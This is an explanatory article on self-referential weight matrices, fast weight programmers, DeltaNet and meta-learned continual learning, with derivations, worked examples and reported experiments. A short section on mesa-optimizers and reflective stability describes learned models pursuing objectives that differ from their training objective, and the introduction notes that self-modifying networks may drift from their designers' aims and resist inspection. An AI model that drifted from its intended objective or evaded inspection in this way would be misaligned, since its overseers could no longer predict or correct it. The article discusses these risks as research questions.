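# Self-referential weight matrices and nested learning: networks that rewrite their own update rules

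## How a network's update rule can itself be learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and it learns by changing them. In most networks, an update rule written by people computes the next weights from the current weights and new data, and the network cannot change this rule. By contrast, a self-referential weight matrix (SRWM) outputs both an answer to each input and changes to all of its own entries, including the entries that will produce the next changes.

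Jürgen Schmidhuber described self-referential weight matrices in 1992 and 1993, but practical studies remained rare for decades. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues presented HOPE, a language model architecture with memories that modify themselves. They treated a model and its training as optimization problems at several levels, each with its own data and objective. They wanted to address the fact that large language models stay largely static after deployment, able to use the text in front of them but not to gain lasting abilities from it. A network that alters how it learns might keep adapting, but it might also drift from what its designers trained it to do. It would also be harder for an outsider to inspect, because the rule that determines its next change can itself change.

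### A fixed rule applied from outside

Training usually starts from a loss function $L$, a number that measures how badly the network's output misses its target. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_t; x_t)$$

Here $W_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $x_t$ for a training example and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A separate program runs the network, computes the gradient, subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient from the weights, and repeats. People choose the loss, the learning rate and the form of the rule, and the weights cannot change those choices. When training ends, the program stops and the weights keep their last values, however much new data the network processes.

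### Fast weights, keys, values and queries

Fast weights change while the network reads an input sequence, whereas slow weights change only in training. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) trace the idea to work in the 1980s that combined the two. They write that Schmidhuber's 1991 design was the first in which a network learned by gradient descent to compute the changes to another network's fast weights. Networks of this type are now called fast weight programmers.

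In the basic version, which Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, set out in full, three slow matrices turn each input $x_t$ into three vectors: a key $k_t = W_K x_t$, a value $v_t = W_V x_t$ and a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$. The key is the address at which the memory is written, the value is the content written there, and the query is the address from which the memory is read. One write and one read then take a line each:

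$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = W_t q_t$$

The term $v_t k_t^{\top}$ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of the value times the $j$-th number of the key. A fast matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million entries, too many for a slow network to output one by one at every step, but with the outer product the slow network can specify a change to all of them by outputting two vectors of 1,000 numbers each.

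When a query equals a stored key of length one, the memory returns the stored value, because the key's dot product with itself is one. It also returns a share of the values stored under any overlapping keys. Keys at right angles do not interfere, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ of them, and Schlag and colleagues point out that storing more than $d$ associations must cause retrieval errors. Adding also does not correct what the memory already holds, so if the same key and value arrive twice, the memory returns twice the value.

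### The delta rule

The remedy is to write only the difference between the wanted value and the one already stored at the key. This is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960, and it follows from gradient descent on a squared error. Take the error that the fast matrix makes at the current key:

$$E(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert v - Wk \rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big(v_i - \sum_j W_{ij}k_j\Big)^2$$

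Differentiating with respect to a single entry gives $\partial E/\partial W_{ij} = -(v_i - (Wk)_i)\,k_j$. Collected into a matrix, these derivatives are $-(v - Wk)k^{\top}$, again an outer product. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta_t$ is then

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

Schlag and colleagues built the delta rule into a fast weight programmer, now known as DeltaNet. The rule is ordinary gradient descent, but the network applies it to its fast weights as it reads, and the slow weights produce the input, target and learning rate for each step.

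A memory with two dimensions shows one write and one read. Suppose the value $(2, 1)$ sits at the key $(1, 0)$ and the value $(0, 3)$ at the key $(0, 1)$. The new value $(4, 3)$ now arrives for the key $(1, 0)$, with a learning rate of 0.5. The memory currently returns $(2, 1)$ for that key, so the error is $(2, 2)$ and half of it is $(1, 1)$. The write is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

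A read with the query $(1, 0)$ returns $(3, 2)$, halfway between the old value and the new one. A read with $(0, 1)$ still returns $(0, 3)$, because the two keys are at right angles. With a learning rate of 1, the first read would have returned the new value, $(4, 3)$. The purely additive rule would have left $(6, 4)$ at that key, which matches neither value.

The length of the key affects whether repeated writes make the error grow. Each write multiplies the error at its key by $1 - \eta\lVert k\rVert^2$, a factor that *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) derives as an eigenvalue of the update. For a key of length 1 and a learning rate between 0 and 2, the factor stays between −1 and 1 and the error does not grow. For a key of length 2 and a learning rate of 1, the factor is −3, so every repetition of the same write triples the error and flips its sign. Implementations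 therefore scale every key to length 1, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats as a requirement.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

The slow weights are learned through ordinary training across many sequences, called the outer loop. The inner loop is the change of weights within one sequence. The outer loop optimizes the network's performance during or after these changes, so it favors slow weights that make the inner learning go well. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

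Its simplest form leaves the inner rule alone and learns only where it starts. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, gave a small network the task of fitting a sine wave from a handful of points, a few-shot problem. Every task had its own wave, with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a phase between 0 and π. In the inner loop the network took one gradient step on ten points from one wave, turning the starting weights $\theta$ into adapted weights $\theta'$:

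$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta)$$

The outer loop then measured the loss of $\theta'$ on fresh points from the same wave and adjusted $\theta$ to reduce that loss across many waves. The result is a meta-learned initial state, which is a set of starting weights that the outer loop has chosen to help an inner learner. After this training, five points were enough for a good fit. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, the adapted network continued the wave correctly into the other half. A network trained on the same waves in the usual way, without an inner loop, could not adapt from so few points, because different waves had conflicting outputs for the same input.

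Meta-learning the starting weights also helped in a language model. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) let a model keep training on the text it reads, with prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the inner loss. In a toy model without attention, inner training barely helped when it started from conventionally trained weights, but starting from meta-learned weights brought the model close to the performance of one with full attention. Their models with 3 billion weights update only part of each block in the last quarter of the network. The team froze the attention, embedding and normalization layers in the inner loop because updating them there made the outer loop unstable. They also added a static layer to each updated block to protect knowledge from earlier training.

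The inner and outer losses can differ. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026), the inner loss is next-token prediction on a set of reasoning attempts, while the outer loss measures the adapted model's performance on the downstream task. The inner learner never computes the outer loss, so any improvement it makes on the downstream task is due to the outer loop, which optimizes the starting weights for that task.

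In DeltaNet, the fast matrix typically starts at zero, and the outer loop trains the slow weights that generate keys, values, queries and learning rates. A self-referential matrix holds both its initial contents and the procedure for changing them. In the version presented in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022), gradient descent trains only the layer's initial matrix.

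### What may change at run time

Networks differ in how much of this machinery can still change after training, and the possibilities can be ordered into levels. The lowest level is the stored content. Above it are the keys and values that determine what is written, then the learning and forgetting rates, and finally the objective that the writes serve. At the middle levels, a quantity can vary even when the weights that generate it are fixed. For example, a frozen matrix $W_K$ produces a different key for each input, but always the same key for the same input. A network fully reaches these levels only when it rewrites the weights that generate the quantity.

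An ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is at the lowest level of self-modification. Its attention layers add each token's key and value to a list. To read from the list, they compare the current token's query with every key, use the softmax function to turn the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and average the values weighted by those shares. As the list grows, its existing entries and the network's weights stay the same.

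A linear transformer stands on the first rung. Without the softmax, the attention output is a plain sum that can be regrouped:

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} v_\tau\,(k_\tau^{\top} q_t) = \Big(\sum_{\tau \le t} v_\tau k_\tau^{\top}\Big)\, q_t$$

The bracket on the right is the fast matrix of the basic fast weight programmer. Schlag and colleagues showed that linear transformers are such programmers, apart from a normalizing factor. Linear transformers replace the growing list with a matrix of constant size whose content changes at every token, but Irie and Gershman report that ordinary transformers still retrieve precise details much better.

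DeltaNet generates a learning rate for every token. Gated DeltaNet adds a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old memory before each write, and Kimi Delta Attention, as *KDA+* (2026) describes it, has a separate forgetting factor for each component of the key. Frozen slow weights compute these values in all three models. A self-referential matrix, by contrast, also updates the entries that produce its keys and learning rates, so the same input can later lead to a different write.

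Each of these update rules has an objective, whether or not it is written down, and Irie and Gershman list them. The additive rule is a gradient step that increases the match $v^{\top}Wk$ between the target value and the retrieved one, the delta rule reduces a squared error, and forgetting amounts to a penalty on large weights. In DeltaNet, both the squared-error formula and the weights that produce its target $v$ stay fixed while the network runs. A self-referential matrix keeps the formula but computes the target from its own current entries. HOPE's memories also generate their own targets. In *VisionHOPE* (2026), a version for images, five memories supply the quantities for their own later updates, and only the projection that produces the queries is not part of this loop.

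| Network | Stored content | Source of keys and values | Source of the rates | Objective of a write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | List grows, entries stay | Frozen weights | None | None |
| Linear transformer | Changes | Frozen weights | Constant | Fixed match, target from frozen weights |
| DeltaNet | Changes | Frozen weights | Frozen weights | Fixed squared error, target from frozen weights |
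| Self-referential matrix | Changes | Changes | Changes | Fixed squared error, target from changing weights |

### Mesa-optimizers, and two meanings of stability

An inner learner with its own objective resembles a mesa-optimizer, a more general concept from earlier AI safety research. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is the base optimizer. If it produces a model that is also an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the training objective. In the paper's example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to pursue doors or red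 things, and because both objectives produce the same training score, the difference shows only in a maze with blue doors.

Fast weight programmers partly fit this definition. Irie and Gershman draw the connection because training on an external loss yields a network that reduces a local loss as it processes its input. But Hubinger and colleagues meant objectives that no programmer specified. In DeltaNet, people wrote the squared-error formula, and training found only the weights that produce its keys and targets.

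A construction by von Oswald and colleagues (2023), which Irie and Gershman work through, shows that a basic fast weight programmer with the additive rule can carry out a step of gradient descent. The network reads pairs of an input and the correct answer. With suitably chosen slow weights, each key carries the input and each value carries the error of a simple linear predictor. The sum of the outer products is then, up to its sign, the change that one step of gradient descent on the squared error over all the pairs would make. The construction proves that such slow weights exist, so you can't tell from the written update rule alone which learning algorithm a network carries out.

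Numerical stability means that repeated updates do not make the weights grow without limit. It depends on the arithmetic of the updates, not on the network's objective. It fails, for example, when a key is so long that each update triples the error.

A system that can change itself is reflectively stable if it keeps the same objective after the change. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) call an AI's alignment reflectively stable if the AI, given the choice to modify itself, remains aligned to the same goals. A reflectively stable system can still have a bad objective. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that values only paperclips, which is reflectively stable because it would build only successors that value only paperclips.

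## The self-referential weight matrix, from 1993 to 2022

In DeltaNet, frozen slow weights generate every write to the fast matrix. Another network could rewrite the slow weights, and one more could rewrite that network, but the network at the top would always have fixed weights. Schmidhuber's alternative, first described in 1992, was a single network that can read and change all of its own weights, including those that control the reading and changing.

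### An address for every weight

Schmidhuber's 1993 paper *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* describes a recurrent network, in which the activations of units at one time step feed back into the units at the next. Every unit has a connection to every non-input unit, so a network with $n_I$ input units and $n_y$ other units has $(n_I + n_y)\,n_y$ connections, each with its own weight.

Each weight has a binary address. To read a weight, the network puts its address on a group of units that Schmidhuber calls analyzing units, and one time step later the weight's value arrives at an input unit named val:

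$$\text{val}(t+1) = \sum_{i,j} g\big(\lVert \text{ana}(t) - \text{adr}(w_{ij})\rVert^2\big)\, w_{ij}(t)$$

Here $\text{ana}(t)$ is the pattern on the analyzing units, $\text{adr}(w_{ij})$ is the address of the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and $g$ is a smooth function that is close to 1 when the two match and close to 0 otherwise. To change a weight, the network puts an address on another group, the modifying units, and the size of the change on one more output unit, $\Delta$:

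$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\, g\big(\lVert \text{adr}(w_{ij}) - \text{mod}(t)\rVert^2\big)$$

Suppose a weight of 0.3 has the address 0000000101. If the analyzing units show this address, val becomes 0.3 at the next step. If the modifying units show it while $\Delta$ is −0.1, the weight drops to 0.2. If that weight is on a connection into a modifying unit, the network has changed how it will choose the next weight to modify.

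Binary addresses keep the number of special units small. Schmidhuber (1993) points out in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* that an output unit for each weight would not work, because a network of this kind always has more weights than units. An address needs only as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of weights, rounded up. For example, a network with 10 input units and 22 other units has 704 weights, and ten bits are enough to address all of them, since they give 1,024 addresses. Ten of the 22 units could then serve as analyzing units, ten as modifying units and one as $\Delta$, which would leave only one ordinary output unit for the network's task.

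### What training minimizes, and what it costs

The network also sees its own mistakes. Whenever there is a target $d_k$ for an output $o_k$, a special input unit shows the difference $d_k - o_k$ one step later. Training minimizes the sum of the squares of these differences over the whole sequence:

$$E_{\text{total}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\sum_{k} \big(d_k(t) - o_k(t)\big)^2$$

This is the ordinary squared error of supervised learning, and the design has no separate reward for self-modification. Gradient descent adjusts only the weights with which the network starts each sequence:

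$$w_{ab}(1) \leftarrow w_{ab}(1) - \eta\,\frac{\partial E_{\text{total}}}{\partial w_{ab}(1)}$$

Computing that derivative takes many operations. In a conventional recurrent network, an initial weight affects the error only through the activations. Here it also affects every later change the network makes to its weights, so the algorithm has to track how each current weight depends on each initial weight. With $n$ weights, there are $n^2$ derivatives, and updating each one takes a sum over the bits of an address. The computation per time step is therefore of order $n^2 \log n$, however long the sequence is. (The abstract of the paper on the weight matrix gives $n \log n$, but Schmidhuber's derivation in the same paper gives $n^2 \log n$.) The network with 704 weights needs about half a million derivatives, with ten address bits for each, and a network with a million weights would need a trillion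 derivatives.

The network cannot change the principle that training must favor algorithms with better evaluations. Schmidhuber writes, "We may not allow the system to change this basic rule of the game." The equations for reading and writing weights are also fixed. Within these limits, the network may change its weights in ways quite unlike gradient descent, but the outer loop keeps such behavior only if it lowers $E_{\text{total}}$.

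Schmidhuber's main criticism of his own algorithm was that it depends on separate training sequences. After each sequence, it discards the final weights that the network has produced for itself and starts the next sequence from the initial weights, which gradient descent has adjusted. He suggested testing the final matrix against the best one so far and keeping the better one, but he would have preferred a system that learns to divide a single continuous input stream into useful training sequences.

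Schmidhuber offered the design as a thought experiment to show that a network could run and improve its own weight-change algorithm. Besides the computation it required, he expected many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small adjustment improves even though much better settings exist elsewhere. *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change Algorithm* (1993) leaves experiments to future work. The papers show that the gradient exists and how to compute it, but they contain no trained network that had learned a useful way to change itself.

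### One matrix that writes to itself

In 1993 Schmidhuber also compared his network with the brain, observing that people cannot set a chosen synapse to a chosen value and seem to influence their synapses only indirectly, for instance by creating "keys" and "entries" to associate with each other. The version that Irie and colleagues published in 2022 is also indirect. It replaces the addresses of single weights with the keys, values and queries of fast weight programmers, so one write can change the whole matrix.

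At each step, the current matrix $W_{t-1}$ multiplies the input to produce the output $y_t$, a key $k_t$, a query $q_t$ and a number $\beta_t$ that sets the learning rate.

$$[\,y_t,\; k_t,\; q_t,\; \beta_t\,] = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

The function $\phi$ is the softmax that attention layers use. For image classification, Irie and colleagues did not apply it to the input. The matrix has one row for each number it produces. With 16 inputs and 16 outputs, it has 16 columns and 49 rows, with 16 rows for the output, 16 for the key, 16 for the query and one for the learning rate.

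The matrix then reads two values from itself, one at the key and one at the query:

$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t), \qquad v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)$$

The value $\bar v_t$ is what the matrix currently stores at the key, and $v_t$ is what it will try to store there instead. Finally, the matrix writes the difference back at the key:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}$$

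The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps $\beta_t$ to a learning rate between 0 and 1. This last line is the delta rule, and its form never changes. In DeltaNet, a value has one component for each output, but here both values have 49, one for each row of the matrix, so the update also changes the rows that will produce the next key, query and learning rate.

In the 2022 layer, $q_t$ and $k_t$ are the direct successors of the two groups of special units from 1993. Irie and colleagues call $q_t$ the analyser-query because it determines what the matrix reads, and $k_t$ the modifier-key because it determines where the matrix writes. The 2022 layer has no special inputs for errors. In the classification experiments, the correct labels are part of the ordinary input, and the network has to learn how to use them.

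Substituting the two reads into the write shows what the rule can do:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\Big(I + \sigma(\beta_t)\,\big(\phi(q_t) - \phi(k_t)\big)\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}\Big)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Every column of the new matrix is a mixture of the old columns. The input affects which columns mix and how strongly, but it never enters the matrix as content, as it does in DeltaNet, where the value is a direct transformation of the input. After any number of steps the matrix equals the initial matrix $W_0$ times some square matrix. In the example with 49 rows, the square matrix has 256 entries and $W_0$ has 784, so the layer can change all of its entries but cannot give them arbitrary values. In practice, Irie and colleagues used four learning rates, one each for the rows that produce outputs, keys, queries and learning rates. The four groups of rows can then change by different amounts,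 which loosens this restriction.

### A worked step

In the smallest possible case, with one input and one output, the matrix is a column of four numbers. Let the rows be 0.5 for the output, 1 for the key, 2 for the query and 1 for the learning rate, and let the input be 1. The example leaves out the normalizing function $\phi$. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so with $\phi$ the key and the query would always be equal and the matrix would never change.

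Multiplying by the input gives $y = 0.5$, $k = 1$, $q = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. The learning rate is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Reading at the key multiplies the column by 1, and reading at the query multiplies it by 2, so the difference between the two values is the column itself. The write is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5\\ 1\\ 2\\ 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.73 \left[\begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 2\\ 4\\ 2 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.5\\ 1\\ 2\\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\right]\cdot 1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87\\ 1.73\\ 3.46\\ 1.73 \end{pmatrix}$$

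Every row has grown by a factor of 1.73. For the same input of 1, the output is now 0.87, the key is 1.73, the query is 3.46 and the learning rate is $\sigma(1.73) = 0.85$. A DeltaNet layer would have produced the same key, value and learning rate as before. The self-referential matrix has changed both its content and how it will make the next write, although the formula for a write is the same.

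The example also shows why the normalizing function matters. The second write multiplies every row by about 3.5, and the third by about 39. With the softmax, no component of a key or query can exceed 1, so a single write cannot cause such large growth. Some growth is still possible, however. The formula for $W_t$ implies that each write multiplies the gap between what the matrix stores at the query and at the key by $1 + \sigma(\beta_t)\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}(\phi(q_t) - \phi(k_t))$. This factor is usually below 1, but it is 1.04 for a normalized key of $(0.6, 0.4)$, a normalized query of $(1, 0)$ and a learning rate of 0.5. Irie and colleagues write that they were at first unsure whether the updates would stay stable over long episodes.

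### What gradient descent trains

Gradient descent trains only the initial matrix $W_0$ of each self-referential layer, by backpropagating the error through all the self-modifications in a sequence. The layer itself produces every later matrix by modifying the previous one. As in 1993, each new sequence starts from $W_0$.

The self-referential layer is also only one part of a larger network. Irie and colleagues replaced a transformer's attention layers with self-referential ones but kept its feedforward blocks. The weights of those blocks, and of the convolutional network that processes the images, stay fixed after training. In their follow-up, *Accelerating Neural Self-Improvement via Bootstrapping* (2023), Irie and Schmidhuber used three self-referential layers, each split into 16 heads, which are small matrices that work side by side on different parts of the input. Each head takes 16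 numbers as input and has 52 rows, four of which produce learning rates. That makes about 40,000 self-modifying weights. The same type of model had 3.6 million trainable parameters in the 2022 experiments, so the self-modifying part is about one percent of the network.

Self-reference also makes training harder to speed up. A program can compute all of DeltaNet's keys, values and learning rates for a sequence in advance, because they depend only on the layer's inputs and frozen weights. In a self-referential layer, each key depends on the matrix produced by the previous write. Irie and Gershman note that self-reference can widen the range of computations a network can perform, which researchers test with formal languages, but makes training inefficient. In the 2022 experiments with games, the self-referential network processed 1,700 steps per second, compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500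 for networks without fast weights. The speeds were comparable on image classification.

### Learning new classes from a few images

The first experiments used few-shot classification to test whether the self-modifications were useful at all. Each episode draws five classes at random and assigns them the labels 1 to 5 in random order. The network reads a few labelled images of each class, then classifies a new image from one of the five. Because the labels are shuffled in every episode and the test classes never appear in training, the network has to learn the assignment as it reads. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

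Irie and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and Mini-ImageNet, a collection of color photographs of 100 kinds of objects. With one example per class, the self-referential network reached 97.4% accuracy on Omniglot and DeltaNet 97.2%, and both reached 47.0% on Mini-ImageNet. With five examples per class on Mini-ImageNet, the self-referential network reached 61.4% and DeltaNet 62.7%. Its best version was smaller, with 3.6 million trainable parameters against 5.5 million. On a third dataset, FC100, it was slightly ahead, with 44.5% against 43.2%. An earlier version of the paper reported 57.1% there because of a bug in how the test data were shuffled.

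Methods built for few-shot learning did better on Mini-ImageNet. With five examples per class, Finn and colleagues' model-agnostic meta-learning reached 63.1%, and HyperTransformer, a transformer that generates the weights of an image classifier, reached 67.1%. In their conference talk, Irie and colleagues called the few-shot test a "sanity check". The self-referential network passed it, but being able to change how it generates its keys gave it no advantage over DeltaNet.

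Differences of one or two percentage points are also hard to interpret. The published error margins reflect the choice of test episodes but leave out variation between training runs. Irie and colleagues report that this variation is typically high on these tasks, and that with some random starting points a model stayed near 20% throughout training. Changes to the training loss can matter more than the architecture. Irie and Schmidhuber later trained the same kind of network so that its predictions after five examples per class would match those it would make after seeing ten more. This raised accuracy on Mini-ImageNet from 60.6% to 63.3%, a gain twice as large as the gap between the self-referential network and DeltaNet. The same configuration brought no gain on another dataset, tiered-ImageNet.

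### Changing the task in the middle of a sequence

A network's ability to change its own way of learning should help most when the task changes. Irie and colleagues therefore joined two streams of images, one from Omniglot and one from Mini-ImageNet, into a single sequence. The network had to classify each image as it arrived and received the correct label one step later. At step 74, the images switched from one dataset to the other without warning.

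Both architectures were difficult to train for this. In many configurations, the networks learned to guess an unused label whenever a new class appeared, which raises accuracy on first encounters, but they then failed to learn from the labels they received. Large batches of training sequences helped most. In the successful runs, accuracy dropped at the switch and then recovered.

The main result is that the self-referential network classified 53.3% of the Mini-ImageNet images correctly when they came second, and DeltaNet 50.4%. By the tenth image of each class, the figures were 58.0% and 54.8%. Irie and colleagues took this as evidence of rapid adaptation. They also ran the test in the opposite order, which allows a check on that reading:

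| Dataset and position | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, first | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, second | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, first | 50.7% | 53.5% |
| Omniglot, second | 92.2% | 92.9% |

On Mini-ImageNet, the advantage is 2.9 points after the switch and 2.8 points before any switch, so most of it cannot come from adapting to the change of task. On Omniglot, the advantage grows from 0.1 to 0.7 points when the dataset comes second, as one would expect from a network that adapts how it learns, but the effect is small and the paper gives no error margins for it. The self-referential network was probably just better at learning from delayed labels in this mixed training. The experiment does not show whether that is due to self-reference or to another difference between the two layers.

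### Six games

For the third test, Irie and colleagues used ProcGen, a set of video games with program-generated levels, which lets researchers train an agent on some levels and test it on others. They trained each agent on six games together, for 300 million steps on 200 levels of each game, and tested it on 600 new levels. They repeated the training three times. The agents differed only in the module between the image-processing network and the output. One agent, a control, had the self-referential layer without its self-modification, so the matrix only computed outputs.

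On new levels, the self-referential agent averaged 20.0, on a scale that makes the games comparable. DeltaNet scored 18.6, and the control without self-modification 15.3. A plain feedforward agent scored 16.4, and one with an LSTM, a common recurrent network with fixed weights, 15.7. The standard deviations were between 1.6 and 1.9, so the lead over the control is fairly clear, but the lead over DeltaNet is smaller than the standard deviations. On the training levels, DeltaNet scored slightly higher than the self-referential agent, 35.0 to 34.6.

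Another variant returned the matrix to its initial state every 50 steps. It scored only 16.1 on new levels, so the self-modifications have to build up over longer stretches of an episode to be of use. The raw scores on new levels show where the gains occur:

| Game | No self-modification | Reset every 50 steps | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 4.7 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
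| Fruitbot | 24.6 | 25.2 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| Leaper | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Maze | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Plunder | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Starpilot | 49.6 | 48.6 | 53.9 | 54.6 |

Bigfish and Starpilot account for most of the difference. When Irie and colleagues trained agents on Bigfish alone, those with and without self-modification scored about the same. When they trained each agent on all six games, the Bigfish score on new levels fell from 15.8 to 4.7 without self-modification, but only to 9.0 with it. This fits the idea that the matrix adjusts itself to the game being played. But DeltaNet, whose slow weights are frozen, scored 7.8, so ordinary fast weights provide most of that benefit.

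A smaller experiment came closer to isolating an additional level of learning. Irie and colleagues kept DeltaNet's fast matrix but replaced its frozen slow weights with a self-referential matrix, so the network that programs the memory could also reprogram itself. They trained both versions for 800 million steps on four games in which the agent sees only a small area around itself and needs to remember the rest. The extended network scored higher than DeltaNet on the training game levels (59.0 against 51.8) but about the same on new ones (38.5 against 38.0, with standard deviations of more than 3). Irie and colleagues called the result preliminary because the models had only two layers.

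### The claim of unlimited meta-levels

Irie and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2022 paper that self-referential networks can, in principle, learn to learn, learn to learn to learn, and so on. They had earlier built a network in which one fast weight programmer generates the slow weights of another. Part of their reasoning is that folding all the levels of such a hierarchy into one matrix removes the fixed programmer at the top. A change to the rows that produce keys then alters later changes to those same rows, and this can continue indefinitely.

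In 1993, Schmidhuber argued that such a network can implement any computable way of turning its weights and errors into weight changes, within its limits of time and storage. A digital computer with limited memory works by repeatedly applying Boolean functions, which turn zeros and ones into other zeros and ones, and units in a recurrent network can imitate these functions. With enough units, and enough time steps before the next input arrives, the network can therefore carry out any computation that a given computer completes in a fixed number of cycles. Since the network's inputs include its own weights and errors, and its outputs include changes to its weights, these computations include procedures for changing the weights. Such a procedure may modify itself, and also modify how it modifies itself.

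This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. The argument also assumes that the weights doing the computing stay constant, so an ordinary recurrent network with fixed weights can imitate the same computer and store what it learns in its activations. Researchers have trained such networks to learn since the 1990s. The LSTM that Irie and colleagues tested reached 59.0% on Mini-ImageNet with five examples per class, about two points below the self-referential network. It needed 7.5 million parameters and twice as many training steps, and in many configurations it did not learn at all. The practical benefit of changing weights is more room to store what the network learns, because a layer with $d$ units has on the order of $d^2$ weights but only $d$ activations.

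It is also unclear how far the 1993 argument applies to the 2022 matrix. The 1993 network can take many steps per input and set any single weight to a chosen value, whereas the 2022 layer makes one write per input, always using the delta rule and mixtures of its own columns. Irie and colleagues do not prove that this layer can represent every learning algorithm.

Their experiments do not measure levels of learning either. The control in the games switches off all self-modification at once. A more direct test would let the output rows change while keeping the rows for keys, queries and learning rates fixed, but the paper reports no such variant. The only evidence from inside a trained network is that the learning rates in the games stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, although they could have taken any value between 0 and 1, so the network made little use of its ability to vary how strongly it learns.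 It may have made more use of its changing keys and queries, which Irie and colleagues did not analyze. They planned to design tasks that measure self-improvement specifically.

The self-referential weight matrix does not meet Schmidhuber's later standard for "true" recursive self-improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), he counts the networks of 1992 as gradient-based recursive self-improvement, but describes the "true" kind as self-modifying code inside a framework that lets only useful modifications survive. His example is the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. In the self-referential weight matrix, only the outer loop selects for usefulness. Once training ends, the matrix carries out every write it generates, whether or not the write helps. Irie and colleagues caution that nothing guarantees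 that the self-modifications will preserve the training objective in the long run. One response is to include more of what the designer wants in the outer loss. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) did this in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* by training self-referential matrices not to forget earlier tasks.

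## Two ways to supply an objective: a continual-learning loss, and selection without an outer optimizer

Irie and colleagues, in work on forgetting first published as "Automating Continual Learning", kept the outer loop and changed the loss it minimizes. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, removed the outer gradient descent and let self-modifying networks compete for computing time.

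### A loss with a term for the old task

In continual learning, a network learns tasks one after another, without access to the data from earlier tasks. Under ordinary training, learning the second task tends to destroy the skill acquired on the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The network usually has enough capacity for both tasks, since it can learn them well when it trains on them together. Irie and colleagues therefore attribute the forgetting to the learning algorithm, which reduces only the error on the current data. Earlier remedies changed the algorithm by hand. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. Irie and colleagues instead used gradient descent to search for a self-modification rule that avoids forgetting.

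Each training sequence contains labelled images from Task A, followed by labelled images from Task B. Call the self-referential matrix $W_A$ after the first part and $W_{A,B}$ after both. At the end of each part, the network classifies new images, called queries, whose labels it does not see. The outer loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\Big[\log p(y^A \mid x^A; W_A) + \log p(y^B \mid x^B; W_{A,B}) + \log p(y^A \mid x^A; W_{A,B})\Big]$$

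where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label $y$ of a query $x$. The trainable parameters $\theta$ include the initial matrix, which influences both $W_A$ and $W_{A,B}$.

The first term measures how well the network has learned the current task, Task A. The second measures how well it then learns Task B, so it favors changes during Task A that leave the network able to learn the next task. The third measures performance on Task A again after the network has learned Task B, so it penalizes forgetting and favors rules that use the data from Task B to improve on Task A.

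Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on A, then 0.8 on B, but only 0.2 when it returns to A. The three loss terms are 0.11, 0.22 and 1.61, for a total of 1.94. Most of the gradient comes from the third term, which penalizes forgetting A. Without that term, the loss would be 0.33 and the network would look well trained.

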